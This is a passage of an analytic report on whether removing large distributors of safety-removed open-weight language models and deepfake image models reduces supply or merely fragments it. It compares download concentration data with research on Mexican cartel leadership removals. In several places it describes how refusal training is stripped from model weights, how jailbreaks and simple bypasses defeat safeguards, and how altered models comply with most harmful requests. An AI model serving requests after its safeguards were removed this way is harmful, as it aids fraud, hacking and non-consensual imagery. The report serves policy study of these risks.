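# Does targeting major distributors of unsafe AI models suppress the supply or fragment it?

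## Unsafe models and the people who distribute them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, which NPR, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, likens to the knobs and dials on a machine. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published open-weight models. A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its owner's servers. Users send it requests over the internet, and the owner can log or refuse them and close accounts. A developer that publishes weights gives up this control, because people can run the model offline and the developer cannot see what they ask it.

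Anyone who holds the weights can also change them. A loose community of hobbyists and small firms removes protections the developers built in, or adapts image models to make fake sexual pictures of real people, and shares the results. A few accounts and sites handle much of the distribution. If a host or a government removed them, unsafe models might become harder to get, or smaller distributors might continue the supply.

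### Refusal, and models without it

Training a language model on large amounts of text does not reliably teach it to refuse requests, so developers add refusal later, in safety training. People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust its weights so that it favours some kinds of answer over others. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model on the ratings and uses it to score the first model's answers. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the weights from the ratings without a second model. After either method, the model will usually refuse a request for a bomb recipe. The refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so someone with the weights file can remove it and keep nearly all of the model's other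 abilities.

Companies also put safeguards around a model. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which trades abroad as Z.ai, said that it had trained its GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and that it also had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026. Someone who runs a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

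A *safety-removed model* is a language model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. People who share such models call them "uncensored" or "abliterated". The alteration is permanent, unlike a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets an unaltered model to answer a request it should refuse. A company can patch the models on its own servers against a jailbreak, but it can't change a safety-removed model stored on someone else's computer.

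A *deepfake model* is an image model, or a small add-on to one, designed to produce pictures of an identifiable person. Sokhansanj left image models out of the study, partly because they tend to be much smaller than language models. People run and alter them at home more routinely, and researchers have more trouble tracking them. Most of the counts that follow therefore concern language models.

The term *unsafe model* covers both kinds because it describes what a model will do, regardless of what its user intends. The head of an AI security company told NPR that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a counterterrorism researcher said police might use one to simulate an attack.

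### From a laboratory to someone's computer

Several parties usually handle an unsafe model before anyone uses it. 10a Labs (2026) mapped this supply chain for thousands of models in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. One case in the report covers every stage, starting with a model from the French laboratory Mistral.

Mistral trained a language model with 24 billion weights and published them. The training gave the model its abilities and was by far the most expensive step in the chain.

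A *producer* is an account that makes and first publishes an unsafe model. A company that sells access to AI models hired an established producer to remove the refusals from a Mistral model, and reports that the result refuses 2.2% of the time. Most of the knowledge was already in Mistral's file, so the producer mainly made the model more willing to answer. This was the most commercial case that 10a Labs found. Sokhansanj, judging from the names of repositories (the folders in which accounts publish their files), thought most suppliers were individuals or small teams.

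The *repackagers* came next. These accounts convert other people's models into compressed formats for ordinary computers and publish the copies. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 24 billion weights takes up 48 gigabytes, while a mid-range graphics card has perhaps 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. Rounding every weight to four bits shrinks the file to about 12 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Community accounts published 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model.

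10a Labs regards repackaging as the step that makes a published model usable. Sokhansanj's data give some reason to doubt this. In that study, 47.5% of the repositories showed signs of compression, but they drew only 10.1% of the tracked downloads. The download figure is rough because Sokhansanj inferred compression from names and tags without opening the files, but it suggests that many people download the full-size versions.

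A *host* stores models and serves downloads. Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, held over two million models in September 2025. Sokhansanj's keyword search identified 8,608 repositories among them as probably safety-removed. Civitai is best known for image models. Ollama runs a registry that lets users install a model with a single command. That convenience seems to matter a good deal. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a safety-removed model. Of these, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face.

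The application is the program a person opens. For the Mistral-based model, 10a Labs counted 77 GitHub repositories, including chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. That count includes programs that call the company's paid service instead of running the downloaded model, so it overstates use of the download. Of all 1,643 applications, 10a Labs classed 411 as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

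Producers, repackagers and hosts are all *distributors*, but the effect of removing one depends on its role. If the producer of the Mistral-based model lost its account, the 73 copies would stay online. A host that banned the model would remove every copy on its own site at once, but not the copies on other sites.

### What the altered models will do

Sokhansanj tested 20 safety-removed models and five models with their safety training intact on 50 unsafe requests. An AI model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them. They covered fraud, disinformation, incitement and breaches of European and Chinese regulations, and nearly all were worded without trickery. Another model, GPT-5, classified the answers. In a sample of 300, its classifications of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time. On average, the intact models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the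 requests, and the safety-removed models with 80.0%.

The comparison has weaknesses. The averages cover 20 altered models but only five intact ones, so they do not come from matched pairs. Sokhansanj did test one DeepSeek model in both forms, and it complied more often after the alteration. Some requests test Chinese rules on political content, and few people outside China would call a model dangerous for answering those. Compliance also measures only whether a model is willing to answer, not whether its answer is correct.

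None of this comes close to closing the gap between the intact and altered models. The intact DeepSeek model, which seems to have had weak safety training, complied with 39% of requests and raised the intact group's average. The other four averaged about 14%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), rose from almost zero in the intact models to more than 75% in the altered ones. Only about 3% of the altered models' responses failed or were nonsense. Size made no consistent difference, so a model that fits on a home computer can be as compliant as one several times larger.

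How much that willingness matters depends on what the model can do, and that changed in 2026. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter and republish the model. The model has 320 billion weights, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

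A month later Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the detailed results. One test asked the models to write complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, for known bugs in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero on the same set.

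Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks, and these worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The 100% figure came from a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered. That copy refused 2% to 12% of a separate set of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90% before the alteration, and did no worse on science questions. Other people posted modified versions online within days of the model's release.

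Anthropic competes with Z.ai and does not publish its own weights, so it has a commercial interest in this result, as Vonk points out. Other testers put GLM-5.3 further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best American models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, measured a longer lag. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Even by these less alarming measurements, a capability reaches anyone who wants it within months. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested slightly older models, estimated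 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is only slightly reassuring after less than six weeks, since attackers seldom announce which software they used. Hardware also limits who can run the model. Its 320 billion weights fill about 160 gigabytes even at four bits each, so a user would have to rent data-centre machines. The unsafe models that run on a laptop are much weaker for now.

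### The kingpin strategy

Police have dealt with concentrated suppliers before. The *kingpin strategy* focuses on capturing or killing the leaders of criminal organizations, in the hope that a group without its leader will lose the contacts and discipline that hold it together. The US Drug Enforcement Administration adopted it under that name in the early 1990s, and Mexico's government began targeting cartel leaders in much the same way in late 2006. Some of the organizations split, violence rose, and drug trafficking continued.

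The same approach is attractive for unsafe models because five of 1,303 accounts served about 60% of the downloads that Sokhansanj could track. The same worry also applies. If those accounts vanished, their users might move to dozens of smaller ones, or to sites that have no rules and ignore complaints. The comparison is loose in places, since a takedown here usually means that a host deletes files or closes an account, and the distributors have no territory to fight over. But removing a large supplier may still redistribute the market more than shrink it.

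### Three outcomes that a takedown can change

Arguments about takedowns tend to run together three things that can move separately.

*Availability* is how easily a person who wants a working unsafe model can find, obtain and run one. The definition includes running the model because a 48-gigabyte file is of little use to someone with an old laptop. *Suppression* is a lasting fall in availability.

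The number of distributors and how evenly they share the traffic are a separate matter. *Fragmentation* is the spread of supply over more and smaller distributors. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent. The index is 100², or 10,000, for a market with a single supplier and close to zero for a market with many tiny ones.

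*Visibility* is the share of distribution that researchers, hosts or police can observe. It is already incomplete. Hugging Face publishes download counts for each repository but not for each user, and Sokhansanj could not get download figures for 837 of the 8,608 repositories. Nobody counts the copies that people pass on privately.

The table uses invented figures. One distributor has 60% of the downloads and four others have 10% each. A takedown removes the largest distributor, and six months later ten distributors of equal size share the remaining downloads.

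| | Before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| People who get an unsafe model running within a day, out of 100 who try | 80 | 50 |
| Distributors | 5 | 10 |
| HHI | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Downloads a month | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of downloads that researchers can see | 90% | 50% |
| Downloads that researchers count | 90,000 | 30,000 |

Supply has fragmented here: the number of distributors has doubled, and the HHI has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Availability has also fallen, and if it stays down, the takedown has suppressed supply too. A takedown can therefore both fragment and suppress supply, so the appearance of new distributors is not enough to show that it failed.

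In the last two rows, real downloads fell by 40%, but researchers would report a fall of two thirds because part of the traffic moved to where they couldn't observe it. A researcher who looked only for fragmentation could just as easily miss that a takedown had failed. If a single successor had picked up all the large distributor's users, the number of distributors and the HHI would be the same as before, even though the takedown had achieved nothing.

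## How concentrated the supply of unsafe models is

Nobody has measured the whole supply of unsafe models. Researchers have counted the parts they can see, mostly accounts and downloads on Hugging Face, programs on GitHub and uploads to Civitai. In some of these counts a handful of accounts dominates, and in others thousands of people each supply a little. Both can be true because making, repackaging and hosting a model are different jobs, and some are much more concentrated than others.

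### Who serves the downloads

The download figures for safety-removed models come from *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained any of 18 terms, such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak", and excluded those whose models did not generate text. On 9 September 2025 this left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. People had downloaded them 43.1 million times, not much more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single popular model from Alibaba.

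The top five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%. Those twenty held only 54% of the repositories, so their models were also downloaded more than average. One account, a repackager, held 1,593 repositories and served 21.5% of all downloads. The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of providers, which would be about 65 accounts. That can't be right, since the top twenty alone served 85.8%.

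Hugging Face as a whole looks less concentrated. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used the site's internal download records and found that the top five developers had about 40% of downloads of models published between August 2024 and August 2025, and the top ten had 53%. Part of the difference from Sokhansanj's results may arise because Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, while Sokhansanj had only the public totals.

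Those public totals are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Someone may download the same model again each time they start a new cloud machine. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, adds that bots and automated software tests inflate the figures, especially for small models. The totals can also undercount users, since a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers from its own copy. *The ATOM Report* nonetheless found that other usage data follow the same trends as Hugging Face's downloads, so the ranking of accounts is probably more reliable than the totals.

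Lifetime download totals also favour old accounts. One account in Sokhansanj's top twenty had published many popular compressed models but had become less active by the time of the study. The five accounts with the most downloads to date may therefore not be the ones people rely on now.

### Who makes the models and who copies them

10a Labs counted producers and repackagers separately in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Its researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 producers they already knew to be prolific. They used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories they found, and it rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original safety-removed models and 8,164 repackaged copies, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

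Repackaging unsafe models is far more concentrated than producing them. At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. The 22 most productive accounts made 31% of the originals. At least 1,011 accounts repackage models, but three of them made 52% of the copies. The largest made 36%, using a partly automated process and a public page where people can request conversions. Only 24% of producers also repackage, so if Hugging Face closed every repackager's account, about three quarters of the producers would still have theirs.

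Two of the three leading repackagers may be a single supplier. The operator of the third-largest account says it belongs to the same team as the largest, and together the two accounts made 40% of the copies. Safety-removed models are also a sideline for the third-largest account, making up 364 of its more than 26,000 models. The second-largest account has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data.

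The largest repackager's account holds 36% of the copies, but closing it could make a smaller share of the models unavailable, because other publishers may offer the same ones. *EvoCache* (2026), a study of ways to deliver language models to web browsers faster, examined ordinary models in GGUF, the most common compressed format. At least two independent publishers offered 61 of the 100 most-downloaded models, and the median number of publishers per model was three. If safety-removed models follow the same pattern, people could get many of the largest repackager's models in the same format elsewhere. 10a Labs does not report how many exist only in that account.

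10a Labs did not have people check GPT-5's sorting of the repositories, so its error rate is unknown. GPT-5's accuracy in Sokhansanj's compliance tests can't be used to estimate it, since sorting repositories is a different task. The search method may also exaggerate how concentrated production is, because the researchers collected everything from 15 known producers but included a model from an unknown account only if it matched a search term.

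### Why the totals differ

Published totals for safety-removed models range from about 6,000 to more than 15,000. NPR reported over 6,000 in May 2026, counting only models that Hugging Face listed as "abliterated". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer, reported more than 6,500 in July using a slightly wider set of tags. An online catalogue that tracks these models hourly has reached 15,000. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead inferred what a model would do from the models and training data it was built from.

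| Count | Data up to | Models or repositories | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | not given |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608 | 1,303 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | March 2026 | 12,360 | about 1,800 |
| NPR | May 2026 | over 6,000 | not given |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | over 6,500 | not given |
| Online catalogue | 2026 | over 15,000 | over 3,600 |

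The 12,360 repositories include 178 datasets and 547 blends of several models, as well as the originals and copies. The 1,800 accounts are the producers and repackagers combined, with accounts that are both counted once.

The tag counts are low partly because uploaders choose their own tags and many leave them out. The catalogue's total is high partly because it counts every repackaged version. The catalogue also covers months after 10a Labs stopped collecting, when production was growing quickly because a new tool had automated the alteration.

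Keyword searches include some harmless models and miss some unsafe ones. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which could bring in ordinary storytelling models. A search by name also misses models whose uploaders don't advertise what they do. Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on 2,436 language models that they had already labelled, mostly from the developers' descriptions. It classified 74% correctly, compared with 99% for their own method.

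Their total, however, covers more than safety-removed models. It includes any model without adequate safeguards, even if its developer never added any. An early Mistral model comes first in their list with 20 million downloads, and the top ten models account for nearly half of all the downloads they counted. Laboratories published some of these models and would be unaffected if Hugging Face closed hobbyists' accounts.

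Most of these figures count repositories, and several repositories can hold the same model. Researchers can't easily remove the duplicates by comparing files. *EvoCache* identified 738 cases in which different publishers offered the same model at the same level of compression, and in 724 of them the publishers had no model file in common.

By any of these counts, safety-removed models are a tiny share of what Hugging Face stores. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, found 2,669,509 public repositories there on 28 February 2026. The 12,360 models that 10a Labs identified are less than 0.5% of that total.

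### Which models people build on

Upload counts are a poor measure of which models people use. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub applications, of which 499 (30%) use a model from the Dolphin family, made mostly by one producer. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to Ollama, which offers Dolphin models by default, and secondarily to the producer's large output.

A different producer leads when applications are weighted by popularity. Its models power only 109 of the applications, but these have 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 stars that GitHub users gave to the whole set. Stars are public bookmarks, so they are weak evidence of use. Still, the average application has only about seven stars, and many of the 499 Dolphin applications may have hardly any users.

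Lin and colleagues looked more directly for criminal use by searching seven directories of AI tools, and found 52 web services running on models without safeguards. Some offered hacking help or malicious code, and others offered erotic role-play, in some cases involving children. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. The 52 services drew on 98 different open models, which does not suggest they all depended on one or two producers.

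The researchers found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Experienced members gave newcomers scripts and instructions for building cheap substitutes for WormGPT and similar paid chatbots. The listings show that criminals use these models, but not how often. The study also classes adult role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, although much of this content is legal in many countries, so its broader totals for malicious use are too high.

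### Deepfake models

In 2024, most of the deepfake models that researchers found were on one host, but no single account dominates the supply. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Uploaders used the tag loosely, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

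These models came from 2,804 accounts. The most active account uploaded 975 of them, or 2.8% of the total, and half of the accounts uploaded just one. Because no account had a larger share, the HHI for uploads is at most about 280. Downloads were also spread out. The 100 most popular models accounted for less than a tenth of them, probably because each model usually depicts one person. A user who wants pictures of a particular actress has little use for a model of somebody else, so the total number of models is a poor measure of how easily that user could replace the one that Civitai deleted.

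To compare two hosting sites, Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 image models from two popular families. About 2,080 were deepfake models, and nine out of ten of those were on Civitai. The count excludes models shared elsewhere. It is also out of date, because Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that some of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face.

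Other deepfake models don't appear in a search of either site. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of discussions on the message board 4chan, describes people sharing models through file-sharing services and written guides. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the safety-removed language models on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms. Sokhansanj argues that these alternatives are much less popular and that there is no sign that supply is concentrated differently on them. That may be right, but hardly anyone has studied how concentrated supply is on these alternatives.

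### What the index would show after a takedown

The figures for repackagers are detailed enough to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). According to 10a Labs, the five largest accounts made 2,905 (35.6%), 936 (11.5%), 364 (4.5%), 218 (2.7%) and 127 (1.6%) of the 8,164 copies. The squares of these percentages add up to about 1,427, of which the largest account contributes 1,266.

About a thousand other accounts made the remaining 3,614 copies. 10a Labs does not give their individual totals, but together they add at least 2 points to the HHI, if they all made roughly the same number, and at most 68, if a few dozen made nearly as many as the fifth-largest account and the rest made hardly any. The HHI is therefore between about 1,430 and 1,500, roughly what it would be with seven suppliers of equal size. It rises to between 1,750 and 1,810 if the largest and third-largest accounts count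 as one team.

Suppose Hugging Face closes the largest account and nobody replaces its copies. The total falls to 5,259. The second-largest account's share rises from 11.5% to 17.8% only because the total is smaller. The HHI drops to between 390 and 550, equivalent to between 18 and 26 equal suppliers. The index alone would suggest that the market had fragmented, although no new supplier had appeared and no remaining supplier had grown.

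The next table compares this with what would happen if other accounts republished everything that Hugging Face had deleted.

| What happens to the largest account's copies | Copies online | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| The account stays open | 8,164 | 1,430–1,500 |
| Nobody replaces them | 5,259 | 390–550 |
| 29 new accounts republish about 100 each | 8,164 | 210–270 |
| One new account republishes them all | 8,164 | 1,430–1,500 |
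| The second-largest account republishes them all | 8,164 | 2,240–2,310 |

The HHI falls sharply when more than a third of the copies disappear for good, but it also falls sharply when 29 newcomers restore all of those copies. If a single account restores them all, the HHI stays the same or rises. Judging whether a takedown worked therefore also requires counting the copies still online.

Downloads would measure concentration better than copies, since a repackager can publish hundreds of files that nobody wants. Sokhansanj's published shares imply an HHI for downloads between 900 and 1,450, depending on how the top five accounts divide their 60.6%. A drop in that figure after a takedown would be just as ambiguous, because recorded downloads might fall if people gave up, switched to sources that aren't tracked, or already had the file.

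## What removing drug-trafficking leaders did to their organizations and to violence

Most of the research on how losing a leader affects a drug organization comes from Mexico, where President Felipe Calderón began his campaign against the cartels in December 2006. In March 2009 his government published a list of the 37 traffickers it most wanted, and by January 2011 soldiers and federal police had captured or killed 20 of them. That was twice as many as the two previous governments had caught, according to *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015). *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015) reports that by the end of 2010 the national homicide rate was 150% higher than before the campaign.

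The Mexican research helps in judging takedowns of model distributors, even though distributors don't fight over territory. It shows how organizations respond to losing a leader and how hard it is to establish that enforcement caused what followed.

### How a capture can lead to more killing

Mexican trafficking organizations are more loosely organized than the word "cartel" suggests. Calderón and colleagues describe semi-independent local cells that earn money in their own territory and pass it to the lieutenant who runs their region. The lieutenants answer to the kingpin, who coordinates the regions.

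When a drug-trafficking organization loses its leader, its members may fight over who takes over. Members join mainly for money, so many of them could plausibly lead, and no court decides who succeeds the leader. Jane Esberg, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, quotes a senior officer on what happened after one organization lost its leaders: "nobody accepted the other's leadership and they started betraying and fighting each other."

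Rival organizations may attack as well. Two groups can leave each other alone for years because each would lose more in a war than the territory is worth. Capturing one group's leader weakens it, so the other has less to lose by attacking. The groups can't prevent this by agreement, since nobody enforces contracts in a black market. They fight hardest over ports, airports and border crossings, where the winner can ship its own drugs and tax everyone else's.

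Removing leaders may increase violence in a third way, by weakening control over local cells. Long-distance trafficking requires coordination, and senior leaders often have an interest in stopping their cells from preying on local people. Once the chain of command breaks, a cell may find extortion and kidnapping easier than moving drugs across the country. More of the victims would then be outside the drug trade, and the deaths might come later than those in a succession fight.

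Newcomers can also enter the market, because the customers are still there. In *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, Phillips (2015) expects removing a leader to weaken the organization and reduce violence for a while, until the group fragments and newer groups emerge.

Calderón and colleagues give a different fourth mechanism, in which traffickers retaliate against the state. They had too little data to estimate it. Clashes between traffickers and the authorities accounted for less than a tenth of the deaths in the government's database of drug-related killings.

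These mechanisms don't all increase the number of organizations. A succession fight can end with one winner in charge of the whole organization, and a successful attack by a rival can reduce the number of groups. Homicide figures are therefore a poor guide to fragmentation.

### Separating the capture from the war around it

A simple before-and-after comparison can attribute a rise in homicides to a leader's capture when homicides would have risen anyway. The authorities may find it easier to catch a leader whose organization is already at war, since his enemies have reasons to inform on him. Poiré and Martínez made roughly this argument in 2011, replying to critics of the government that troops were sent in after the turf wars had begun.

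Calderón and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with data on 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed between December 2006 and December 2010. Death certificates don't show whether a killing was drug-related, so the researchers counted homicides of men aged 15 to 39, which tracked the government's count of drug killings more closely than homicides in any other combination of age and sex.

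The researchers made two comparisons. The first covered only municipalities where the government removed a leader at some point, and compared those that had already had a capture in a given month with those that had not yet had one. For the second, they compared each municipality with a group of places that had no capture, weighted so that their combined homicides matched the municipality's as closely as possible over the five and a half years before the capture. They treated any later gap in homicides as the effect of the capture.

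In the six months after the government removed a leader, homicides of young men in a municipality were 31% higher than they would otherwise have been by the first comparison, and 36.5% higher by the second. Homicides among the rest of the population rose by about 34%. After six months, the estimates were still positive but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The twin matches a municipality's past homicides, but it can't account for an event that coincides with the capture. If two groups started fighting in the same month, the method would attribute the resulting deaths to the capture. The first comparison also covers only 13 municipalities, and the researchers could follow only 8 of the 18 leader removals for more than a year. They left out Ciudad Juárez, which had a fifth of the country's drug-related homicides in the period, because it was so unlike the rest. They report that including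 it did not change the direction of the results.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2018) followed organizations instead of places. For each of the five organizations or alliances operating when the campaign began, they identified the first leader or lieutenant whom the authorities captured. These captures all took place between August 2007 and December 2008. They then looked at homicide rates wherever each organization had been active before the campaign, using a map that other researchers had built by automatically searching news sites and blogs.

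Homicide rates rose by 60% to 80% in the municipalities where leaders were captured and stayed higher for at least a year. They also rose in distant municipalities where the same organization operated, by 7% at first and 18% after a year. Municipalities next to a capture site showed no clear increase if the organization did not operate there. This is fairly good evidence that a capture unsettles the whole organization, because if captures had merely coincided with local disorder, homicides should have risen more in neighbouring municipalities than in places hundreds of kilometres away.

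Lindo and Padilla-Romo also checked whether violence was already rising before the captures and found no unusual increase. A general social breakdown is an unlikely explanation, because most of the additional victims were working-age men and neither domestic violence arrests nor infant deaths changed. Military operations are harder to rule out as a cause. Homicides did not consistently rise after the large statewide operations, but they rose steeply in every municipality that troops targeted individually, although the rise began before the operation in some places and after it in others.

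The figure of 60% to 80% is based on only five captures, in at most five municipalities. All five took place within sixteen months, when other things were changing in the drug trade. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, whose work Calderón and colleagues discuss, argue that cocaine seizures in Colombia made Mexican smuggling routes more valuable and so more worth fighting over. That would have increased violence mainly in places with traffickers, and neither study could fully remove this effect from its estimates.

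The table shows the two groups of estimates side by side. Results marked "Uncertain" could be due to chance by the usual 5% standard.

| Where, and whose deaths | First six months | Next six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calderón and colleagues: removal of a leader** | | | |
| Same municipality, men aged 15–39 | +31% to +37% | +11% to +19%, uncertain | too few cases |
| Same municipality, everyone else | +34% | +23% to +34%, uncertain | too few cases |
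| Neighbouring municipalities, everyone except men aged 15–39 | +12% to +16%, uncertain | +30% to +34% | too few cases |
| **Lindo and Padilla-Romo: first capture of a leader or lieutenant** | | | |
| Same municipality, all homicides | +60% to +80% | +60% to +80% | +60% to +80% |
| Neighbouring municipalities with the same organization | +28%, uncertain | +17%, uncertain | faded |
| More distant municipalities with the same organization | +7% | +9% | +18% |

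Part of the difference in size and duration probably comes from what each team counted. Lindo and Padilla-Romo used only first captures, so their estimates include the effects of any later captures that the first one made easier. Calderón and colleagues found a delayed rise in violence among neighbouring populations, which is consistent with local cells losing discipline and turning on residents, though the study did not observe the cells directly.

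Even by the larger estimates, captures of leaders account for a minority of the killings. Lindo and Padilla-Romo attribute about 11,600 deaths between 2007 and 2010 to the captures they studied and their consequences, which is 17% of all homicides in the period and about a quarter of the increase in the homicide rate.

### Crackdowns after close elections

The best answer to Poiré and Martínez's argument comes from *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015), which studies crackdowns in general. The National Action Party (PAN) led the federal campaign, and its mayors tended to support it. Dell compared municipalities where a PAN candidate narrowly won the mayor's office between 2007 and 2010 with municipalities where one narrowly lost. The result of a very close election is close to random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Dell checked that they had similar trends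 in violence before the elections.

After a PAN mayor took office, a municipality had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people a year than it would have had under another party's mayor, and the difference lasted throughout the mayor's term. More than 85% of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other. The increase in homicides was concentrated in the municipalities that were probably most valuable to traffickers. Dell concludes that rivals were trying to take territory from organizations that the crackdown had weakened.

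Some of the violence moved to other municipalities. Dell calculated the cheapest road routes to the US border that avoided municipalities with a narrowly elected PAN mayor. When one of these routes shifted into a municipality, the chance of a drug-related killing there in a given month rose from 4.8% to 6.2%.

It is less clear what the mayors did to cause this. Calderón and colleagues object that an earlier version of Dell's study had no direct measure of government action. The published version shows that clashes between police and criminals increased substantially once PAN mayors took office. But a crackdown can involve patrols, seizures and arrests at every level, so Dell's figures don't isolate the effect of removing a kingpin.

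### Arrests, killings and lower ranks

Phillips found that violence fell briefly after leaders were removed and rose later. García-Ponce (2026) reviews this research in *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox* and writes that the temporary fall followed arrests but not killings. A leader in prison may still have enough influence to hold off a succession fight, whereas a death leaves the position clearly vacant.

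This conflicts with Calderón and colleagues' finding that homicides rise in the first six months. They combined arrests with killings and looked only at the municipality of capture and its neighbours, so violence could have fallen elsewhere in the organization's territory. Lindo and Padilla-Romo looked there and found a small increase. The findings are therefore more consistent for the longer term than for the first few months.

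Lower-ranking targets look safer at first sight. Calderón and colleagues found no clear rise in homicides where the government removed a lieutenant, and the Mexico Violence Resource Project, summarizing other research, notes that removing mid-level leaders may reduce violence for a short time. Several details weaken the case:

- The published standard errors imply that the rise in young men's homicides was probably between 4% and 66% after the removal of a leader, and between a 5% fall and a 28% rise after the removal of a lieutenant. The two ranges overlap so much that lieutenants may not be much safer to target.
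- Removing a lieutenant did seem to matter next door. In neighbouring municipalities with an airport, seaport, rail crossing or border crossing, there was an additional rise in the first six months. It was 52% by the government's count of drug killings and 25%, with more uncertainty, by death certificates.
- Three of the five captures that Lindo and Padilla-Romo studied were of lieutenants. Homicides rose in the territory of all three organizations, although in one case only after about half a year and in another perhaps only briefly.

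### The number of organizations

To count organizations, Esberg used "narcoblogs", websites where citizen journalists report on the conflict, to list the armed groups in each Mexican municipality. There were 76 groups in mid-2009 and 205 in late 2020, and at least 543 existed at some point in between. Most were small and local, and one specialized in poaching endangered marine life. The most powerful groups, such as the Sinaloa cartel, also faced more competition. They had no competitor in 47% of the areas where they were present in 2010, and in 29% in 2020.

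Kingpin removals seem to account for some of this. Esberg found that after an organization's leader died or was arrested, an average of one additional group began operating in its territory. That group may have been an existing one that expanded. Esberg also notes that cause and effect may run the other way, because leaders of groups that are already weakening may be easier to catch. The total is also uncertain because blogs would have found more groups if they had become more numerous or more thorough.

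Several of these changes happened together in the state of Sonora. The Sinaloa cartel largely controlled Sonora until Mexico extradited its former leader, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, to the United States in 2017. Guzmán's sons then fought his former lieutenant, a new group called the Caborca Cartel challenged Sinaloa's control, and the Jalisco New Generation Cartel moved in. The state's homicide rate had roughly doubled by 2021.

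Places with more groups tend to have more homicides, but a valuable target can lead to both more groups and more homicides. When fuel prices rose, for example, more groups appeared near pipelines they could steal from. The Mexico Violence Resource Project also reports that beyond some threshold, further fragmentation may not bring more violence.

### Where removing leaders has worked better

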